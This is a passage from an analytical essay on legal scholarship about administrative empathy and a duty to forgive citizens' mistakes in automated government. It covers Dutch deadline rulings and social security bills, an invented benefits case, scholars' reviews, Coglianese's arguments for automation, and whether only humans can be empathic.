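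For deadlines, this is close to the duty Ranchordás proposes. But the tribunal rejected its advocate general's suggestion to generally excuse short delays, for example those of less than a week, and left any major loosening of deadlines to the legislature.

Dutch law on late objections also remains all-or-nothing. In March 2026 the gambling regulator Kansspelautoriteit (2026) found no excuse for a late objection and wrote that it therefore could not weigh the interests at stake. It had to declare the objection inadmissible. Without an excuse, a claimant who stands to lose €50 is treated the same as one who stands to lose her home. Ranchordás wants proportionality to guide forgiveness, but the authority cannot consider it in these cases.

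### Dutch bills on mistakes

A draft bill to strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act would make personal circumstances a separate ground for excusing lateness, according to VBK. In a 2026 debate published by the parliamentary monitor 1848.nl, one member complained that the bill had been missing for years. The inquiry into fraud policy had recommended more personal contact, and members had added a right to make a mistake and a demand for understandable language. On June 23, 2026, the interior minister announced in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Heerma, 2026) that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages, to suit what agencies can manage.

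A second bill, on enforcement in social security, passed the lower house on July 2, 2026. Under one amendment, an authority would by default impose no sanction if the person shows that they plausibly made a mistake. Another adds the word "may" to leave authorities room for exceptional cases, such as someone who comes forward only after years of deliberate concealment. The Dutch claimant would have to show that a mistake is plausible, whereas a French pension fund has to prove bad faith.

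The bill treats repayment, which ruined the childcare families, as a separate matter. Repayment depends on whether it was "reasonably clear" to people that they were receiving too much. The house rejected an amendment that would have required the overpayment to be sufficiently understandable to the particular person. Its sponsor pointed out that about one in five Dutch adults has trouble with reading, writing or arithmetic. But the house adopted a motion to use research on people's capacity to think and act when working out what "reasonably" means.

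Another member proposed requiring authorities to check, on their own initiative, whether any repayment of more than three months' benefit was proportionate, but later withdrew the proposal. It was probably the amendment closest to Ranchordás's idea that authorities should look for what they may have missed. The house instead adopted a motion to monitor authorities' willingness to make such checks. The Senate was still considering the bill in August 2026, according to BILL's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid* (2026), a legislative tracker.

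### An invented example

Suppose that a woman named Marijke goes into hospital in the Netherlands on March 1. The next day, a benefits agency's software finds wages that a former employer recorded for her by mistake, and stops her benefit. The agency puts the decision in an online message box that she activated years ago and never uses, and she gets no email alert. The six weeks for objecting end on April 13. She comes home on April 30, reads the decision on May 6 and objects on May 20. Each of Ranchordás's measures would affect this invented case differently.

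| Measure | What would change | Who would decide | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | A caseworker questions the wage record before the benefit stops | The legislature or the agency, when designing the service | None from Marijke |
| Meaningful contact | The agency phones her first and learns that she is in hospital | The agency | Its own record of the call |
| Offline notice | A letter also goes to her home | The legislature or the agency | A record of mailing |
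| Excused deadline | The agency considers her objection although it is 37 days late | The agency, then a court | A hospital letter, or the agency's failure to check that she wanted no alerts |
| More time for evidence | She gets extra weeks to obtain papers from her former employer | The official handling the objection | Her request to the employer |
| Extra hearing | She explains that she had already left the job | The same official | Her account, which the official can check |
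| Shifted burden of proof | The agency has to show that she earned the wages | The agency, then a court | Payroll or bank records, beyond the software's match |

The letter would not have helped until she came home, and plainer wording would have helped only once she had read the decision. A phone call might have prevented the problem if the agency had her current number and she was well enough to answer.

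Under existing Dutch law she has two grounds for an excuse. The 2021 ruling may help her even without a doctor's letter, because the agency never checked whether she wanted to go without alerts. Her hospital stay counts under the 2024 ruling. On either ground she acted in time, two weeks after reading the decision.

The excuse only gets her objection considered. Getting her benefit back may then depend on who has to prove the wages, since a former employer can be slow to admit a mistake. If she had really earned the money and forgotten to report it, she might have to repay the benefit. A right like the French one would spare her a fine if this was her first breach of the rule and she corrected it in time. Under the Dutch bill, she would first have to make it plausible that she had forgotten.

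## How scholars received the article, and the objections to it

In 2022 the online journal Jotwell, short for the Journal of Things We Like (Lots), published two reviews of the article. Both praise it, but Jotwell exists for scholars to write about recent work they admire, so the praise is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Jaclyn Neo's review appeared on August 2 in the section on international and comparative law. Neo stresses legitimacy, arguing that citizens' acceptance of a government depends partly on whether its bureaucracy can correct errors and soften harsh results. She thinks the Dutch cabinet's resignation demonstrates this. The resignation does show that unjust administration can bring down a cabinet, but it shows less about digital administration in particular, because a strict statute and compliant courts caused much of the harm. Neo also repeats the early 93 percent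 error rate for Michigan, which the state's final review had lowered.

Diane Ring's review followed in the tax section on September 21. Ring accepts the diagnosis and adds an American example of restraint. In 2016 John Koskinen, then head of the Internal Revenue Service, promised to keep serving taxpayers who had no digital access or preferred not to deal with the agency online. But she writes that it "remains unclear" whether the duty to forgive can stay as limited as Ranchordás wants. She suggests putting more of the leniency into rules in advance. For example, a statute could list the kinds of hardship that give someone a right to appeal, which would leave officials less discretion.

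Ring also mentions *"Slack" in the Data Age*, an earlier article she wrote with Shu-Yi Oei. They considered how new data and technology make everyone's mistakes more visible, with the most vulnerable people at the greatest risk of exposure. This suggests that some of the leniency lost to automation may have come from officials missing mistakes rather than forgiving them. If a caseworker in 1995 never noticed that a claimant had left $20 of wages off a form, the claimant escaped a penalty without being forgiven. If much of the old leniency was of this kind, a duty to forgive would create something new rather than restore what was lost.

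Like Ranchordás, Susannah Paul presents empathy as a new value, in her case for administrative justice. Her *Administrative empathy* also takes account of the emotional labor empathy demands. In *How do public servants frame and practise empathy*, Mussagulova et al. (2025) recommend supporting empathy beyond frontline work, including in policy design. This is close to Ranchordás's view that empathy should start before anyone decides a case.

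### Coglianese's case for automation

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, shares Ranchordás's concern about empathy but is more hopeful about automation. Her article repeatedly cites his 2021 essay. He returned to the subject in three later pieces, none of which is a reply to her. *Empathy in an Automated State* appeared in The Regulatory Review in 2022, a few weeks before her article. He then revised the 2021 essay as a book chapter, *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* (2023), and published a short version, *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*, in The Regulatory Review in 2024.

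In the chapter, Coglianese argues that American administrative law can already accommodate most automation. Agencies have to give reasons for their decisions, which looks difficult when machine-learning software finds its own patterns in the data. He compares such software to a thermometer. An official who penalizes a food company for storing perishables too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could explain what its software is designed to do and show that it performs at least as well as the old process. It could check this by having staff decide a random sample of the same cases. Such a trial might have exposed the problems with Michigan's MiDAS early, but only if the staff had not been following the same faulty rules.

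Coglianese also thinks automation serves a main aim of administrative law, which is to control officials' discretion. He writes that human bureaucracies can themselves be "cold and sterile" and that their decisions vary. He cites a study of one Social Security office where the 15 most active judges granted very different shares of disability claims, though the agency sharply disputed parts of the study.

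However, he finds a gap in the law on empathy. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court gave certain welfare recipients a right to an oral hearing before their benefits stopped. But the test for fair procedure it set in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) weighs the private interest at stake, the potential for reducing errors, and the cost to the government. Accurate, cheap software does well on errors and cost, and the test gives almost no weight to listening.

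Coglianese would fill this gap with a right to human empathy, but he advises courts not to recognize a right to a human decision. Software could decide a claim while a person listened to the claimant and offered help. Insisting on a human decision, he argues, would mean accepting all the flaws of human judgment to keep one of its virtues. He hopes automation will free staff to listen and help, and he cites a report that federal employees spend less than an hour a week communicating with people outside their agencies. Penn Today's *The right to human empathy in an automated state* quotes his view that a well-planned transition could make dealing with government "more humane, not less".

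This depends on what agencies do with the time they save. An agency that automates to cut staff will have fewer people left to listen. A sympathetic listener without the power to reopen the case would also have done little for a Michigan claimant facing a 400 percent penalty.

Coglianese accepts in a footnote that compassion may sometimes require an official to override the software. To keep exceptions from undermining the rules, he suggests that the software could estimate its confidence in each result, and officials could show mercy only where confidence is low. But this would exclude many of the people Ranchordás wants to help. If a form arrives five days late because the applicant was in intensive care, the software's confidence that it was late could be high, and officials then could not excuse the delay.

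Ranchordás and Coglianese disagree less about existing law than one might expect. Ranchordás also writes that its principles are flexible enough for many of the challenges of automation. The main difference is that Coglianese mostly wants empathy to accompany a decision, whereas Ranchordás's duty to forgive can change the decision.

### Favoritism and discretion

Ranchordás also discusses the case against empathy in law. Critics fear that empathy would make decisions less predictable and consistent, and that officials could use it to hide corruption and nepotism. She cites Brenner Fissell, who warns that a judge's "heart" would become a new source of law, without democratic authority and often with an elitist bias. She notes that in France, Cedric Meurant has described a legal system in which judges only state the law and so should not show kindness at all.

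Ranchordás replies that emotion is part of law from the start. Legislators may pass a statute in response to one upsetting case, and she finds it ironic that officials and judges must then apply it as if emotion had played no part. But this does not answer the critics, because an official can make an exception in a file that nobody else reads, while legislators vote in public on a rule for everyone. Her better reply is that empathy can take the form of specific legal and procedural reforms. For instance, a rule that the agency must phone everyone who misses a deadline would leave little room for favoritism.

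One objection is that empathy would give officials more discretion to decide as they please. Ranchordás calls this "only partially true" and relies on a 2017 study by Didde Cramer Jensen and Line Pedersen. By her account, they found that street-level bureaucrats' empathy affects their discretionary decisions and can change their everyday priorities. But its effect depended on other things, including citizens' attitude when they approached the official and the balance between the client's concerns and wider administrative ones. The study also indicated that officials' use of empathy reflects more than their personal interests or policy preferences. Ranchordás adds that the limits of discretion shape how officials use empathy, and concludes that better-designed institutions can guide it.

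These findings only partly support Ranchordás's argument. If a pleasant manner earns more empathy, people who are frightened, ashamed or furious after weeks of unanswered calls will receive less, and many of them will be the vulnerable citizens she wants to protect. In a footnote to the same passage, she cites research by Adam Glynn and Maya Sen finding that judges with daughters vote in a more feminist way on gender issues than judges who have only sons. Litigants should not have to depend on the makeup of a judge's family. This evidence supports fixed procedures, such as compulsory phone calls, more than it supports giving officials wider discretion.

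### Forgiving case by case

Ranchordás rejects individualized justice but wants authorities to forgive case by case. In her conclusion, she asks for "concrete human stories" instead of abstract legal principles. She also criticizes human decision-makers who are unwilling "to bend the rules to guarantee material justice". Bending a rule to reach a just result in one case is individualized justice by almost any definition.

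The conflict would be smaller if an authority had to look into each person's situation but could change the outcome only on grounds that the law names. Ranchordás partly supports this reading when she describes the duty as greater diligence in preparing decisions. Ring's list of hardships would work the same way.

A list will always miss someone, however. A woman who misses a deadline because she is hiding from a violent partner may not fit under illness, accident or bereavement. If the legislature adds "other exceptional circumstances" to cover her, much of the discretion returns. Ranchordás's broad idea of vulnerability makes this harder. If poverty, grief, old age and weak digital skills all count, a large share of the people in a benefits program could ask for forgiveness. It is hard to see how she could keep exceptions rare while opening them to every serious misfortune.

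### From a duty to a public value

Ranchordás later returned to the subject with Malou Beck, a doctoral candidate at Tilburg, in a manuscript for a book chapter. *Empathy as a Public Value* (Beck and Ranchordás 2024) treats empathy as one of the ideals, like fairness and transparency, that guide public authorities and the people who work for them. No single value of this kind outranks all the others. A claimant would probably find it harder to enforce such a value in court than a duty.

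In 2022 Ranchordás included responding to others in her definition of empathy, but not in her definition of the duty of administrative empathy. Beck and Ranchordás treat empathy mainly as behavior and write that it ends in an active response. That response can be very modest. The Dutch research funder NWO used to email applicants that they had not been selected if their number was not on the list of awards. Beck and Ranchordás suggest that a sentence such as "We appreciate the effort" would have been welcome, though it would not have changed who got the money.

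Beck and Ranchordás write that empathy as a public value is "not necessarily about altering the outcomes" of dealings with government, but about improving the experience. The earlier duty to forgive went much further, since excusing a late appeal or shifting the burden of proof can change the outcome of a case. A Dutch parent who owed €10,000 because of one undocumented payment needed the debt reduced, which a kinder letter would not have done. The chapter is inconsistent on this, because they later call empathy a crucial tool for securing "equitable outcomes", which must sometimes mean changing a decision.

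Their best practical example is a training program in Bangladesh. Senior officials act as "mystery shoppers" who try to use services outside their own ministry or area of expertise, without any official privileges. They then apply what they learned to their own agency's services. This fits the ex ante side of the 2022 article well, because the officials can fix a confusing process for everyone who uses it.

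Beck and Ranchordás also discuss the objection that empathy leads to inconsistency. If officials forgave first mistakes by people who had not mastered the national language, they could create new inequalities and invite abuse. Officials might also have to judge who deserves empathy most. Citizens who already distrust the government may suspect that empathy is a disguise for nepotism. These problems arise when empathy affects the decision itself. A polite sentence in a rejection letter avoids them because every applicant can receive it.

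The chapter offers some help with deciding who needs support. Beck and Ranchordás borrow Florencia Luna's idea that vulnerability consists of layers, which vary with each person's situation. An upper-middle-class man may struggle with digital government after a difficult divorce, while a person with a learning disability may manage with a supportive partner's help. This is more accurate than a list of vulnerable groups, but an official would need to know a lot about people's private lives to apply it.

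Paternalism is a related danger. Beck and Ranchordás warn that assumptions about what vulnerable groups need can create new vulnerabilities. Asking people what would help them, and letting them refuse help, would reduce this risk.

Empathy can also exhaust the people who have to show it. Beck and Ranchordás cite research on public servants who suppress their own emotions while expressing different ones. Defining empathy as behavior helps here too, because a caseworker can make a phone call or write a clear letter without sharing every claimant's distress. These tasks still take time, so an agency that wants more of them done has to reduce caseloads or hire more people.

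A more serious objection is that kindness to individuals can leave a bad rule in place. Michigan's practice of averaging wages led to thousands of fraud findings that the state later reversed. Forgiving claimants one by one would have helped mainly those who managed to complain, so empathy would have been far more useful in designing the rule.

In separate work on the "invisible citizen", Ranchordás (2024) writes that digital government increasingly disregards individual needs, and that some people do not always have their "life together". She notes that "average citizen", unlike "average consumer", is not an established legal term. Without such a standard, it is harder to argue that a government form demands more than an ordinary person can manage.

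### Whether only humans can be empathic

Ranchordás ends her article by claiming that only human decision-makers can choose to be empathic. Testing this claim requires separating feeling understood from getting an exception. A claimant may feel understood and still lose her benefit, or she may get an exception from an official who was rude to her.

The claim is weak when applied to feeling understood. Language models can now write clear and considerate letters, and a claimant may well find them more empathic than a hurried official's. Beck and Ranchordás weaken the claim further when they write that empathetic behavior may be enough to make many people feel "seen and heard" even if the decision stays the same. If behavior is enough, it is hard to explain why the same considerate letter should not count when software writes it.

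Whether anyone can make an exception depends on the law and on how the agency has set up its system. An official whose rules treat silence as fraud cannot forgive it, however kind she is. Software can extend a deadline after a hospital stay if the agency has programmed it to. A current language model could also read a claimant's explanation and weigh circumstances that nobody had listed in advance. Whether a legislature should give it that power is a separate question, because someone has to answer for the result. Ranchordás's claim is strongest here, because people decide which exceptions a system allows, and citizens can hold an official or a minister, but not software, responsible for that choice.
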